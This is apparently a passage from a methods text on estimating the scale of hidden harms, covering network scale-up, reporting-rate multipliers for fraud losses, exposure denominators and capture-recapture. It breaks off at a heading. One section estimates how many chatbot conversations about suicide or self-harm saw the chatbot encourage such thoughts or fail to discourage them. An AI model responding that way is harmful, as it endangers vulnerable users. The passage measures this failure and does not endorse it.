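The network scale-up method avoids asking people about themselves. Laga, Bao and Niu (2020), in *Thirty Years of The Network Scale-up Method*, trace it to the 1985 earthquake in Mexico City, after which researchers asked residents how many of the dead they had known. If victims make up the same share of people's acquaintances as of the whole population, then

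number of victims = population × victims reported / total acquaintances of the respondents

Suppose 1,000 respondents in a country of 50 million know 300 people each, and together report 90 victims of an AI harm. The estimate is

50,000,000 × 90 / (1,000 × 300) = 15,000

At a prevalence of 0.03%, a survey that asked 1,000 people about themselves would most likely find no victims. Asking them about their acquaintances in effect gathers information on 300,000 people.

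Few people could say how many acquaintances they have, so researchers ask how many people they know in groups of known size, such as doctors or women who recently had a baby. If these groups make up 1% of the population and the average respondent knows three people in them, the average network is about 300 people. "Knowing" someone needs a strict definition. For a study of migrant domestic workers in Jordan, *Survey-Based Estimation of Probe Group Sizes in the Network Scale-up Method* (Laga, 2025) defines it as knowing each other by sight and name, having been in contact in the past 12 months and living in the same governorate.

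*Population Size Estimation of People Who Use Illicit Drugs and Alcohol* cites an earlier study that put the average network in Iran at 308 people. *Population Size Estimation of Men Who Have Sex with Men* found an average of 363.5 in Japan, where previous studies had found about 200. Because the formula divides by network size, using 200 instead of 363.5 would raise an estimate by about 80%.

The calculation also assumes that people know what has happened to their acquaintances. If only a quarter of victims tell the people they know, the 90 reports represent a quarter of the true number, and the estimate becomes 15,000 / 0.25 = 60,000. This 25% is called the visibility factor, the average share of a victim's acquaintances who know. Researchers can measure it by asking members of the hidden group how many people they know with certain first names, and how many of those people know they belong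 to the group. *A review of methods to estimate the visibility factor for bias correction* (Haghdoost, Ahmadi Gohari and colleagues, 2018) collects results for several groups. The last column applies these results to the example.

| Group | Visibility factor | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy drug users, Curitiba | 76% | 19,700 |
| People who inject drugs, Iran | 54% | 27,800 |
| Men who have sex with men, Georgia | 26% | 57,700 |
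| Women who had an intentional abortion, Iran | 8% | 187,500 |

The visibility of AI harms might fall outside this range. A fake nude can circulate through a school until most of the victim's acquaintances know about it, whether or not she tells anyone. Fraud victims, by contrast, might tell very few people. If 60% of them each told three of their 300 acquaintances, the visibility factor would be 0.6%, and the same 90 reports would imply 2.5 million victims.

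Sampling error is small by comparison. A formula in Laga and colleagues' review gives the standard error as

√(population × estimated victims / total acquaintances) = √(50,000,000 × 15,000 / 300,000) = 1,581

This produces a 95% interval of about 11,900 to 18,100 around the uncorrected estimate, but it leaves out uncertainty about network size and visibility.

Researchers can reduce the visibility problem by asking only about close friends. *Social Network‐Based Induced Abortion Incidence Estimation in Burkina Faso* compared two definitions of a friend and found that both produced higher estimates of the abortion rate than direct questions. Estimates based on a "best friend" needed less correction than those based on a confidante. Because each respondent reports on fewer people, researchers need more respondents to learn of the same number of cases.

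### Counting people outside the sampling frame

Unlike oversampling or list experiments, network scale-up can count people who could never have been in the survey. If everyone on the sampling frame answered the question about acquaintances, the number of victims would equal the total number of reports divided by the average number of people who would report each victim, as Feehan and Salganik (2014) explain in *Generalizing the Network Scale-Up Method*. For example, 90 reports from 1,000 people scale up to 4.5 million reports from a frame of 50 million. That implies 15,000 victims if 300 people would report each one, and 60,000 if 75 would. The victims could be homeless, in prison, six years old or dead, and do not have to be on the frame as long as people on it knew them.

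But people in these groups may have fewer acquaintances than others do. A man who has spent years in prison, for example, may know few people outside. If victims have half as many acquaintances as other people, the basic formula gives an estimate that is half their true number. *Estimating and Correcting Degree Ratio Bias in the Network Scale-up Method* (2023) proposes a correction that needs no extra data, and reports that it substantially reduced the resulting bias in simulations and two real datasets.

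False reports make estimates too high, and Feehan and Salganik observe that earlier scale-up research seems to have ignored them. They could be common with AI harms, because respondents would have to judge whether AI played a part in something that happened to someone else. If 30 of the 90 reports concern ordinary scams, the uncorrected estimate should be 10,000 rather than 15,000. As with direct questions, it would be better to ask about the event first and AI second.

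### Checks against other methods

In 2010, UNAIDS and the World Health Organization classed network scale-up as still under development because of its biases, and later comparisons have been mixed. Haghdoost and colleagues describe a study of 563 Iranian university students that compared scale-up with a technique that disguises individual answers. Scale-up estimated that 8.1% had drunk alcohol in the past year, while the other technique estimated 16.8%. For methamphetamine, the estimates were 1.2% and 7.2%. Scale-up relies on what people know about their acquaintances, and hidden drinking or drug use would explain these gaps. But the disguised answers may also have produced estimates that were too high, because careless responses push that technique's estimates towards 50%.

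Scale-up estimates can be higher or lower than those from other methods. *Estimating the Sizes of Populations at High Risk for HIV* reports that scale-up in Curitiba produced an estimate of heavy drug users ten times as high as one based on service records and a survey. In Ukraine, the initial results in *Size estimation of key populations and 'bridge populations'* seemed too low compared with other data. Because no one knows the true size of these groups, such comparisons can show that at least one method is badly wrong, but not always which one.

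The Jordanian study had a firmer basis for comparison because it also asked about occupations that have official figures. Laga concluded that researchers can estimate the size of these reference groups from respondents' own answers when no census figure is available. The data on acquaintances were still imprecise, and in one governorate the estimated average network was 430 people, with a 95% interval from 55 to 1,605.

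The nearest precedent for AI harms comes from the Philippines, where researchers used household surveys and network scale-up to study the sexual abuse of children to produce new images and livestreams. WeProtect's *Scale of Harm* reports an estimate of nearly half a million children, about 1 in 100. Adults answered on behalf of children whom no interviewer could have questioned safely. A similar survey could ask about AI-made sexual images, but it would need its own visibility factor, the adjustment for cases respondents don't know about, because adults may not hear about pictures that children share among themselves.

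## Scaling up from complaints and company statistics

Few AI harms have a survey of their own, so analysts often start from the cases that people report and scale them up. Besides the count, they need a reporting rate, which crime surveys obtain by asking victims whom they told. Then

number of harms = reported cases / reporting rate

If 1,000 people complain to a regulator about a type of fraud, and 20% of victims complain, there were about 5,000 victims. Dividing reported losses by a reporting rate also gives total losses, if the rate is the share of losses reported and not the share of victims who report.

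A small error in the assumed rate changes the estimate more when the rate is low. The table starts from 1,000 complaints and shows the estimate if the true rate is two percentage points above or below the assumed one.

| Assumed rate | Estimated victims | If the rate is 2 points higher | If the rate is 2 points lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2,000 | 1,923 | 2,083 |
| 20% | 5,000 | 4,545 | 5,556 |
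| 10% | 10,000 | 8,333 | 12,500 |
| 4% | 25,000 | 16,667 | 50,000 |

Reporting rates for fraud are often near the bottom of this table, and they are hard to measure because the data have to come from victims. If 1.25% of adults suffer a fraud in a year, a survey has to reach 40,000 adults to find 500 victims. With a reporting rate of 4%, only 20 of those 500 would have complained. Sampling error alone would put the rate between 2.3% and 5.7%, so 1,000 complaints could represent between about 17,500 and 44,000 victims.

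### Two totals for fraud against older Americans

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, scales up fraud reports every year for Congress. The reports come from Consumer Sentinel, a database of complaints made to the FTC or passed on by other organisations. People aged 60 and over reported losing nearly $2.4 billion in 2024. The FTC (2025) estimated that their true losses were $10.1 billion on one set of assumptions and $81.5 billion on another. These estimates suggest that older people report either about 24% of their losses or about 3%.

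The FTC's own surveys of consumer fraud were one possible source for the reporting rate. The economist Keith Anderson analysed them and found that 4.8% of victims had complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private organisation that handles complaints about companies. But most of these frauds were small, and people who lose their savings may complain at a different rate. In the 2017 survey, half of the victims who gave a figure had lost $100 or less, and three-quarters had lost $250 or less.

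The FTC instead took its rates from a 2020 study by Devesh Raval, one of its own economists. Raval took the records of consumers affected by the frauds in nine FTC cases and checked which consumers appeared in Consumer Sentinel. This method did not depend on anyone's memory, unlike the record check in San Jose. On average, 2.0% of victims had complained in cases where the average loss was under $1,000, and 6.7% in cases where it was higher.

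The FTC applied the 2.0% rate to losses under $1,000 and the 6.7% rate to losses between $1,000 and $10,000. For losses of $10,000 or more, it tried both 6.7% and 100%. The table repeats the calculation for older adults, using the rounded amounts that the FTC published.

| Size of loss | Reported | Rate, high estimate | Estimated loss | Rate, low estimate | Estimated loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
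| Under $1,000 | $0.03 billion | 2.0% | $1.7 billion | 2.0% | $1.7 billion |
| $1,000 to $10,000 | $0.22 billion | 6.7% | $3.3 billion | 6.7% | $3.3 billion |
| $10,000 or more | $5.07 billion | 6.7% | $75.7 billion | 100% | $5.1 billion |
| Total | $5.3 billion | | $80.7 billion | | $10.1 billion |

Rounding explains why the high total is slightly below the FTC's $81.5 billion. The gap of about $71 billion between the low and high totals comes entirely from the reporting rate assumed for losses of $10,000 or more. Among people of all ages who reported losing money, 13% had lost that much, but they accounted for 93% of the money. None of Raval's nine cases had an average loss that high, so using 6.7% for these losses is an extrapolation. The FTC calls the total based on a 100% reporting rate "very conservative". A rate of 30% would give a total of about $22 billion.

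The reported losses in this calculation are about $5.3 billion, not $2.4 billion. The smaller figure leaves out people who did not give their age and complaints that reached the database through the FBI. The FTC added both back for its estimate, assuming that, among people with losses of a similar size, those who gave no age were as likely to be over 60 as those who did. Depending on the FTC's assumptions, older people reported about 53% or about 6.5% of their total losses. The 24% and 3% figures are lower because they count losses from some complaints the FTC received as unreported.

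Raval's rates may not represent fraud in general. The FTC uses complaints to choose which companies to investigate, so the companies it takes to court may have attracted more complaints than most. These companies also left records of their victims, while a gang that collects cryptocurrency through a fake website may leave none. And Raval sorted the cases by average loss, while the FTC applies the rates to each person's loss.

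### The $6.3 billion estimate for AI-enabled fraud

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) collects complaints about online crime. Its report for 2025 was the first to count AI-related cases. It listed 22,364 such complaints, with losses of $893 million, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, scaled those losses up to an estimated $6.3 billion.

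The group had developed its method a few months earlier. In March, Consumer Federation of America's *The Scam Economy* (2026) divided the $16.6 billion that IC3 recorded for 2024 by a reporting rate of 14%, for a total of $119 billion. Dividing by 14% is the same as multiplying by about 7.1. In a July update, the Consumer Federation of America applied this multiplier to the 2025 figures, including the AI losses:

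$893 million × 7.1 = $6.3 billion

The 14% is the share of financial fraud victims who told the police, according to the Office of Justice Programs. It comes from a 2017 supplement to the American crime survey, described in *Financial Fraud in the United States, 2017* (Morgan, 2021). Interviewers asked adults about seven types of personal financial fraud, and 1.25% had been victims in the previous 12 months. In a sample of 51,200, that is about 640 victims, of whom about 90 had told the police. Even with simple random sampling, the reporting rate could be from 11% to 17%, which would put AI-enabled fraud between $5.4 billion and $7.9 billion.

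Choosing a different survey would change the estimate far more. The Consumer Federation of America lists several alternatives, and the last column of the table applies each one to the AI losses.

| Source of the rate | Who reported, and to whom | Rate | AI-enabled fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPX1031, a financial company, 2024 | People who encountered scam attempts, to "relevant authorities" | 43% | $2.1 billion |
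| Pew Research Center, 2025 | People who lost money to an online scam or attack, to law enforcement | 26% | $3.4 billion |
| Crime survey supplement, 2017 | Victims of personal financial fraud, to police | 14% | $6.4 billion |
| Global Anti-Scam Alliance, 2025 | Scam victims, to law enforcement | About 10% | $8.9 billion |
| FTC surveys | Victims of consumer fraud, to a government agency | 2.6% | $34.3 billion |

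The group chose 14% because it came from a large official survey about reporting to law enforcement. It also considers the choice cautious because several other sources give lower rates, which would produce higher totals. It describes its estimate for 2024 as a floor.

But 14% is the share of victims who report, and the group applies it to the money lost. Suppose that 900 people lose $1,000 each and 10% of them report it, while 100 people lose $50,000 each and half report it. Then 14% of the victims report (140 of 1,000), but they account for 44% of the losses ($2.59 million of $5.9 million). Dividing $2.59 million by 14% would give $18.5 million, more than three times the true loss. The Consumer Federation of America acknowledges that people with larger losses may be more likely to report them, but says no reliable national figure exists for the share of lost money that is reported.

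The $6.3 billion figure is not a lower bound, because it assumes that victims who did not complain lost as much on average as those who did. The average AI-related complaint to IC3 involved a loss of about $40,000, so the figure implies roughly 137,000 more victims with the same average loss. If those victims lost an average of $5,000 instead, the total would be about $1.6 billion.

Other mismatches could make the estimate too high or too low. Victims may report to the police without filling in IC3's form, or the reverse. The only reporting rate for IC3 itself is a 2018 guess by Donna Gregory, the official who ran it, that 10% to 12% of victims filed complaints. IC3's totals also include businesses, which lost $3.0 billion in 2025 to fraudsters who used compromised or imitated business email. The 2017 survey asked only about personal fraud, so its rate is weak evidence of how often companies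 report.

### Reporting the fraud and recognising the AI

Even a perfect reporting rate for online crime would not be enough for AI-enabled fraud. The FBI identifies AI-related complaints from what victims write and the keywords they use, according to a statement to The Register that Shadow AI Watch quotes. A victim whose complaint describes a cloned voice as "my grandson" does not count. To correct for this, the calculation needs two more figures:

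AI losses = AI-related losses in complaints × share that truly involved AI / (reporting rate × share of AI losses whose victims mention AI when they complain)

The Consumer Federation of America in effect sets both of these shares at 100%. If only 30% of the AI losses in complaints came with a mention of AI, the estimate would rise from $6.4 billion to $21.3 billion. If, in addition, only 60% of the losses blamed on AI involved it, the estimate would be $12.8 billion. It is plausible that some losses are wrongly blamed on AI, since someone who put money into a bogus "AI trading" company would probably mention AI in their complaint even if the fraudsters had written every message themselves.

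Investment fraud shows how large the attribution problem could be. The FBI classed $632 million, or about 7%, of the $8.6 billion in reported investment losses as AI-assisted, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. But Mengesha and colleagues point out that about 85% of investment losses, or $7.28 billion, came from a type of cryptocurrency scam that the FBI associates with AI-generated media. Depending on how many of those scams used AI, the AI-assisted losses already reported to the FBI could be more than ten times the $632 million it attributed to AI, before any correction for victims who never complained.

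Victims of AI-enabled fraud may also report more or less often than other victims. Someone fooled by a convincing imitation of a relative may feel less embarrassed than someone who answered a clumsy email, or may take longer to realise that it was a crime. Multiplying all types of fraud by 7.1 does not account for any such difference, so AI's share of losses stays at 4.3%, the same as in the complaints.

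Consumer Federation of America's press release, *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026), introduced another error by saying that AI-enabled fraud "added another $6.3 billion". The $148 billion already includes that amount, because the AI-related complaints are part of IC3's overall count. Much of the $6.3 billion may also be the kind of fraud that occurred in earlier years, before the FBI began to label it as AI-related.

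For the cryptocurrency scams, Mengesha and colleagues used a much larger multiplier of 20, based on Anderson's 4.8%, to estimate 1.24 million victims from about 62,000 complaints in 2025. But the typical victim in Anderson's data lost about $100, while the average loss in these complaints was about $117,000. If half of the victims with losses this large complain, there were only 124,000 victims. The researchers gave the 1.24 million figure as an illustration and classed the trend in deepfake investment scams as impossible to determine.

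### Counting the opportunities for harm

To tell whether a technology is becoming more dangerous, analysts also have to divide the number of harms by exposure. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, calls the lack of exposure figures the most important unsolved measurement problem in the field.

Self-driving cars are the exception, because miles driven are a natural measure of exposure. Mengesha and colleagues counted 537 reports to the US road safety regulator of crashes that caused injury or property damage in 2024, and 1,021 in 2025. They estimated that the cars drove about 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025. Reported crashes nearly doubled, but the rate fell from 9.4 to about 5.5 per million miles. The 2025 mileage is partly extrapolated from figures published by Waymo, but the true mileage would have to be about 108 million, little more than half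 the estimate, to cancel out the improvement.

For most other uses of AI, it is unclear what to count. Exposure to deepfakes could mean the number of fake files made, the number of people who see them or the number of people they depict. In hiring, Santoro notes that nearly all of the largest American companies use software to manage applications, but nobody knows how many decisions AI affects. Hospitals could measure harm per AI output, per clinician decision that responds to an output, or per patient visit during which a system is running. One hospital stay can involve hundreds of outputs. If a hospital had 10 injuries in 1,000 stays with 200 outputs each, its rate would be one injury per 100 stays or one per 20,000 outputs. Comparing one hospital's rate per stay with another's rate per output would be meaningless.

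Intentional harms are especially hard to estimate because fraudsters do not report how many people they target. The number of fraud victims can easily be divided by the number of internet users, which hardly changes. If fraudsters sent ten times as many messages and fooled twice as many people, the rate per internet user would double, even though each message had become less likely to succeed.

### When to decline to estimate

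Mengesha and colleagues designed a procedure for estimating both harm and exposure from public data. It starts with a question of the form "Among [S] that [O], how many [R] per [T]?" The letters stand for the subject, the opportunity for harm, the risk event and the timeframe. For self-driving cars, the question would specify the level of automation, the miles driven on US public roads, crashes with injury or property damage, and the calendar year. Writing out the question prevents analysts from counting injuries in one year and all crashes in the next.

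The researchers then grade the evidence for harm and for exposure.

| Grade | Method | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the figure from an authoritative source | Mandatory crash reports |
| 2 | Combine several partial sources | Miles driven, from industry estimates and company announcements |
| 3 | Ask experts for a plausible range | A harm with no usable public figures |
| 4 | Decline to estimate | Experts disagree, or their range is too wide |

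A range is too wide if its top is more than a hundred times its bottom. The FTC's two totals would pass because they differ by a factor of eight, but the range of 750 to 160,000 harms in the funnel example at the start would fail. The conclusion gets the lower of the two grades, so excellent data on crashes cannot make up for a poor estimate of miles.

If the evidence is good enough, the researchers compare two periods and choose a category.

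| | Harm per opportunity rising | Harm per opportunity falling |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure rising | Escalating | Mitigating |
| Exposure falling | Concentrating | Receding |

"Mitigating" does not mean that fewer people suffer harm. If exposure triples and the risk per opportunity halves, total harm still rises by 50%.

The researchers declined to classify wrongful arrests after false facial recognition matches. Seven federal agencies had carried out about 60,000 searches over several years, but state and local police, who do most of the searching, publish no complete figures. Campaigners had documented only about two wrongful arrests a year, and these sources don't show how many other arrests were wrongful. For AI-enabled attacks on large financial companies, one data source showed breaches at these companies falling from 117 to 50 in a year while breaches across the financial sector rose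 from 927 to 1,300. The researchers did not trust the apparent fall because many of the sector's breaches were at companies of unknown size and the organisations supplying the data changed from year to year.

### Chatbots and self-harm

The researchers' main example is conversations where people in the United States turn to a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They asked how many of these conversations each year include the chatbot encouraging such thoughts or failing to discourage them. No company publishes this number, so they combined partial sources, which is grade 2 evidence.

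They started with an October 2025 statement from OpenAI that about 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 140 million weekly users in January 2024 and 850 million in December 2025, around 18% of them in the United States. To include other chatbots, the researchers used ChatGPT's share of web traffic to AI services. This gave 34 million weekly US users of all chatbots in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. For a week in December 2025, the calculation is

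243,000,000 × 0.0015 = 364,500 conversations

This adds up to about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. The researchers then used OpenAI's tests of its models on difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm to estimate how many of these conversations went wrong. They put the share of undesirable responses at 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

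| | 2024 | 2025 | 2025 divided by 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 4 million | 12 million | 3.0 |
| Failing conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 |
| Share that failed | 60% | 33% | 0.56 |

The harm per conversation fell to about 0.56 of its former level while exposure tripled, so the researchers chose "mitigating". A simulation that allowed for errors of a factor of two in the harm estimates and 1.5 in the exposure estimates gave weights of 58.6% to "mitigating", 31.6% to "unclassifiable" and 9.8% to "escalating". With errors of that size, the 95% interval around 0.56 runs from about 0.18 to 1.7, so harm per conversation may have risen.

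The simulation treats the errors in harm and exposure as independent, but the researchers calculated harm by multiplying exposure by the share of failing responses. If they overestimated the number of users by 50% throughout, harm and exposure would both be 50% too high and the 0.56 would not change. The fall therefore depends almost entirely on OpenAI's test results, and better user figures will not correct the estimate if those results do not reflect ordinary conversations.

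Annual totals also don't show that the trend reversed during 2025. By the researchers' own figures, about 31,000 conversations a week failed in January 2024. That number rose to roughly 145,000 by July 2025, then fell to about 29,000 by December, when the failure rate was 8%. Total harm was higher in 2025 than in 2024, but by December weekly harm was back to about its January 2024 level, even though chatbots had seven times as many users.

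The estimate involves at least seven extrapolations.

| What the researchers had | What they used it for | Why it might mislead |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15% of users, as of October 2025 | Every week from January 2024 | The people using chatbots, and their reasons, may have changed |
| ChatGPT users worldwide | Users in the United States | Rates of suicidal thinking and openness about it differ between countries |
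| ChatGPT | All chatbots | Companion chatbots attract more teenagers, and other companies' models may respond differently |
| Users per week | Conversations | One person can have several conversations, or continue one for weeks |
| Explicit signs of planning or intent | Anyone seeking support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm | Many people mention such thoughts without a plan |
| Tests on difficult conversations | All relevant conversations | Chatbots may do better in easier cases |
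| Tests of GPT-4o and GPT-5 | Earlier models, and users who chose a different model | OpenAI published no comparable results for models before GPT-4o |

The researchers also had to interpolate between a few published user totals and read some of OpenAI's percentages from charts. ChatGPT's share of the market fell during the period, so a mistake in applying its figures to other chatbots would affect the estimates for 2025 more than those for 2024.

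Even if every one of these steps were accurate, 4 million failing conversations would not mean 4 million injuries. Some people ignore a failing response or get help elsewhere, and some would have hurt themselves whatever the chatbot said. One person may also have dozens of failing conversations. Estimating injuries would require knowing how much a failing response adds to the risk of injury. If one failing conversation in 100,000 leads to an injury that would not otherwise have happened, the 2025 figure implies 40 injuries, and if one in 1,000 does, it implies 4,000. Nobody has measured this added risk, and it would be hard to measure without following users over time. A full account would also subtract any injuries that chatbots prevent.

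### When a trend survives underreporting

Mengesha and colleagues argue that trends can be more reliable than totals because a constant bias cancels out. In symbols, with R for reported cases, H for harms and r for the reporting rate in years 1 and 2,

R₂ / R₁ = (H₂ / H₁) × (r₂ / r₁)

If the reporting rate is the same in both years, the last term is 1 and reports rise or fall in proportion to harm, so analysts do not need to know whether the rate is 14% or 2%. Losses reported to IC3 rose by 25.8% between 2024 and 2025. True losses rose by the same percentage if victims reported the same share of their losses in both years, but did not rise if that share increased from 14% to 17.6%.

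Reporting rates change. The FTC cites a study by two economists who found that an easier-to-use version of its reporting website led to substantially more complaints, with the biggest effect among older people. The FTC's *Protecting Older Consumers 2023–2024* (2024) estimated older people's 2023 losses at $7.1 billion or $61.5 billion. Both totals were considerably higher a year later, but the FTC does not remeasure the reporting rate each year. If older people became more willing to report fraud in 2024, the FTC would count the difference as extra fraud.

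A trend in reports can also mislead when the reporting rate for each type of case stays the same but the mix of cases changes. Suppose victims report 5% of small frauds and 50% of large ones. In one year there are 10,000 small frauds and 1,000 large ones, which produce 1,000 reports. The next year there are 8,000 small frauds and 2,000 large ones, which produce 1,400 reports. Reports have risen by 40% even though the total number of frauds has fallen by 9%.

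IC3's count of AI-related complaints is probably an especially unreliable measure of trends, because it would rise if people became more suspicious of AI or the list of keywords grew, even with no change in the amount of fraud.

Where a reporting rate or other input is uncertain, analysts can work out how far it would have to change to reverse their conclusion. In the chatbot example, the conclusion that exposure tripled assumes that 0.15% of users had relevant conversations each week in both years. Exposure would have stayed flat only if the figure had been about 0.45% in 2024. The conclusion that responses improved is less certain. The improvement would disappear if chatbots had failed in 33% of these conversations in 2024 instead of 60%, and OpenAI published no test results that could rule this out for the models in use at the start of that year.

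## Capture-recapture: estimating missing cases from overlapping lists

To estimate total cases from complaints, analysts need a reporting rate from another source, usually a survey. Capture-recapture instead uses the overlap between two or more incomplete lists to estimate how many cases are missing from all of them. If many of the same people appear on separate lists, probably few people are missing from every list.

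The name "capture-recapture" comes from ecology. Silverman (2014), in *Modern Slavery*, explains the idea with a pond. Someone catches 100 fish, marks them and puts them back, then later catches another 100 and finds that 20 have marks. Marked fish therefore probably make up 20% of all the fish in the pond, so the pond holds about 500. People used similar reasoning long before fisheries scientists did. Binette and Steorts (2021), in *On the Reliability of Multiple Systems Estimation*, trace it to John Graunt, who estimated the population of London in 1661. They also say that the statistician Adolphe Quetelet recommended the method for censuses in the 1820s, then gave it up when a critic questioned its assumptions.

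### Two lists

Suppose the police have a list of 200 victims of some harm and a charity has a list of 150. Thirty people are on both, so the lists contain 320 different people.

| | On the charity's list | Not on the charity's list | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the police list | 30 | 170 | 200 |
| Not on the police list | 120 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Total | 150 | Unknown | Unknown |

The police know about 30 of the charity's 150 clients, or 20%. If they also know about 20% of victims in general, then their 200 cases are a fifth of the total. With n₁ and n₂ for the sizes of the lists and m for the number of people on both, the total is

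N = n₁n₂ / m = 200 × 150 / 30 = 1,000

This is the Lincoln–Petersen estimate. It implies that 680 victims are on neither list.

The estimate tends to be slightly too high because the overlap is in the denominator. If chance had produced an overlap of 25, the estimate would have been 1,200, and with an overlap of 35 it would have been 857. The average of those two figures is 1,029, not 1,000. The statistician Douglas Chapman proposed a correction:

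N = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1 = 201 × 151 / 31 − 1 = 978

Zult, van der Heijden and Bakker (2025), in *Bias Correction in Multiple Systems Estimation*, describe Chapman's version as essentially unbiased and note that the bias it removes can be substantial in small samples. Chapman's version also gives an estimate when the lists have nobody in common, whereas the original formula would divide by zero.

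The usual standard error for Chapman's estimate is

SE = √[(n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)(n₁ − m)(n₂ − m) / ((m + 1)²(m + 2))] = 142

so the 95% interval runs from about 700 to 1,256. The precision depends heavily on the overlap. If the same two lists had only three people in common, the Lincoln–Petersen estimate would be 10,000, and finding one more match would cut it to 7,500.

### Breaking the assumptions

The estimate depends on four assumptions. The population must be closed, meaning that nobody joins or leaves it between the two lists. Analysts must match the records correctly. The lists must be independent, so that being on one does not change a person's chance of being on the other. On at least one list, everybody must have the same chance of appearing.

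The table shows what happens when each assumption fails. In every row the police list has 200 people and the charity's list has 150.

| What goes wrong | Overlap | Estimate | True number of victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Half the victims leave and others replace them | 15 | 2,000 | 1,000 at any time, 1,500 in all |
| Analysts miss a third of the matches | 20 | 1,500 | 1,000 |
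| The lists share a source | 60 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Some victims are easier to find than others | 60 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Another 500 victims could never be on either list | 30 | 1,000 | 1,500 |

In the second row, 500 victims move away after the police compile their list, and 500 new victims arrive before the charity compiles its own. Only 100 people on the police list remain, and the charity finds 15% of them. Analysts can avoid this problem by counting everyone harmed in a particular year and using two lists that each cover the whole year. *Wider applications for dual and multiple system estimation* (van der Heijden and Cruyff, 2020) describes adapted methods for lists that cover different but overlapping periods, regions or age ranges.

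Analysts miss matches when one list misspells a name or gives only a first name and a town. Each missed match lowers the measured overlap, which raises the estimate. Treating two people with the same name as one person has the opposite effect. Ten false matches would raise the overlap to 40 and lower the estimate to 750.

A shared source creates list dependence, meaning that being on one list changes a person's chance of being on the other. Suppose the police refer some victims to the charity, and the overlap rises to 60. The charity now has 30% of the people on the police list but only 11% of other victims. Its clients therefore over-represent victims the police know about, and the estimate falls by half. Böhning and van der Heijden (2015) confirm that both the Lincoln–Petersen and Chapman estimates are too low when people on one list are more likely to be on the other. If the charity instead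 mostly helped people who avoided the police, the overlap might fall to 15, which would double the estimate to 2,000.

Lists can be dependent even if the organisations that keep them have no contact with each other. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 victims have suffered serious harm and are much more likely than the other 800 to contact both the police and the charity.

| | Victims | On the police list | On the charity's list | On both |
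|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious harm | 200 | 120 | 90 | 54 |
| Milder harm | 800 | 80 | 60 | 6 |
| Total | 1,000 | 200 | 150 | 60 |

Within each row the lists are independent, and the formula gives the correct answers of 200 and 800. Applied to the totals, it gives 500 rather than 1,000. Analysts can remove this bias by estimating each group separately, but only if the lists record the characteristic that matters. They could also replace one of the lists with a random sample. If the charity's list had included 15% of each group, the overlap would have been 18 + 12 = 30 and the estimate would have been correct, however uneven the police list was.

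The last row of the table adds 500 never-listed people, who have no chance of appearing on any of the lists used. They change neither the lists nor the overlap, so the estimate stays at 1,000. At best, capture-recapture estimates the number of people who could have been listed.

Errors can also cancel out. If a shared source doubled the overlap from 30 to 60 and poor matching then missed half of it, the analysts would see 30 matches and correctly estimate 1,000. They could not tell from the lists that the estimate was right only by luck.

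### The check on the 2020 US census

The US Census Bureau uses the two-list method to estimate how many people its census missed, with a random sample as the second list. The 2020 check covered 161,000 housing units in a random sample of 10,000 blocks (U.S. Census Bureau, *2020 Census Undercounts in Six States, Overcounts in Eight*, 2022). Interviewers asked who lived there on census day, and the Bureau matched the answers to census records.

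The National Academies' *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023) explains how the Census Bureau tries to keep the two lists independent. Survey staff make their own list of addresses instead of using the census list, and the two operations run separately. Statisticians also allow for characteristics such as age, ethnicity and whether people rent or own, because a household that is hard for the census to reach may be hard for the survey to reach too.

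The national result can be roughly reproduced from the published figures. The census counted 323.2 million people in households, and 94.4% of those records were correct, which is 305.1 million. Of the people in the survey, 94.2% matched a census record. If the census found the same share of everyone, the true household population was

305.1 million / 0.942 = 323.9 million

This is about 0.7 million more than the census counted. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Census Bureau Releases Estimates of Undercount and Overcount in the 2020 Census* (2022) puts the shortfall at 782,000, or 0.24%, which was not statistically different from zero. The two figures differ because of rounding.

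The census total was accurate mainly because large errors cancelled out. The Bureau estimates that the census failed to count 18.8 million people correctly. It also contained about 18.1 million records that were duplicates, were wrong for other reasons, or had details that the Bureau filled in statistically. Some of the filled-in records represent people among the 18.8 million, so the census did not miss all of those people entirely.

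The errors did not cancel out within each group. In the table, a minus sign means that the census counted too few people.

| Group | 2010 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| American Indians and Alaska Natives on reservations | −4.88% | −5.64% |
| Hispanic people | −1.54% | −4.99% |
| Black people | −2.06% | −3.30% |
| Children aged 0 to 4 | −0.72% | −2.79% |
| Non-Hispanic White people | +0.83% | +1.64% |
| Asian people | 0.00% | +2.62% |

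The changes for Hispanic, White and Asian people were statistically significant, but those for Black people and for people on reservations were not. In 2020 the census also undercounted renters by 1.48% and overcounted homeowners by 0.43%.

The Bureau checks these results against a separate estimate based on records of births, deaths, migration and enrolment in Medicare, the health insurance programme for older people. For children under five, this method found an undercount of 5.4% in 2020, almost twice the survey's figure. In 2010 the gap was larger, at 4.6% against 0.72%. List dependence could explain this, since parents who leave a baby off the census form may also forget to mention the baby to an interviewer. The methods disagreed in the other direction about men aged 18 to 29. The survey found an undercount of 2.25%, while the main estimate from official records showed an overcount.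 The survey leaves out college dormitories, where the census had serious problems, as well as nursing homes and remote parts of Alaska.

The survey also got worse between the two censuses. The share of occupied homes where no interview was completed rose from 3.6% to 16.8%, and the share of people in the survey whom the Bureau could not clearly match or rule out rose from 1.9% to 5.6%. Because of the pandemic, some interviewers were still asking in March 2021 where people had been living in April 2020. The published margins of error cover only sampling error, so they don't reflect any of these problems.

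### Three or more lists

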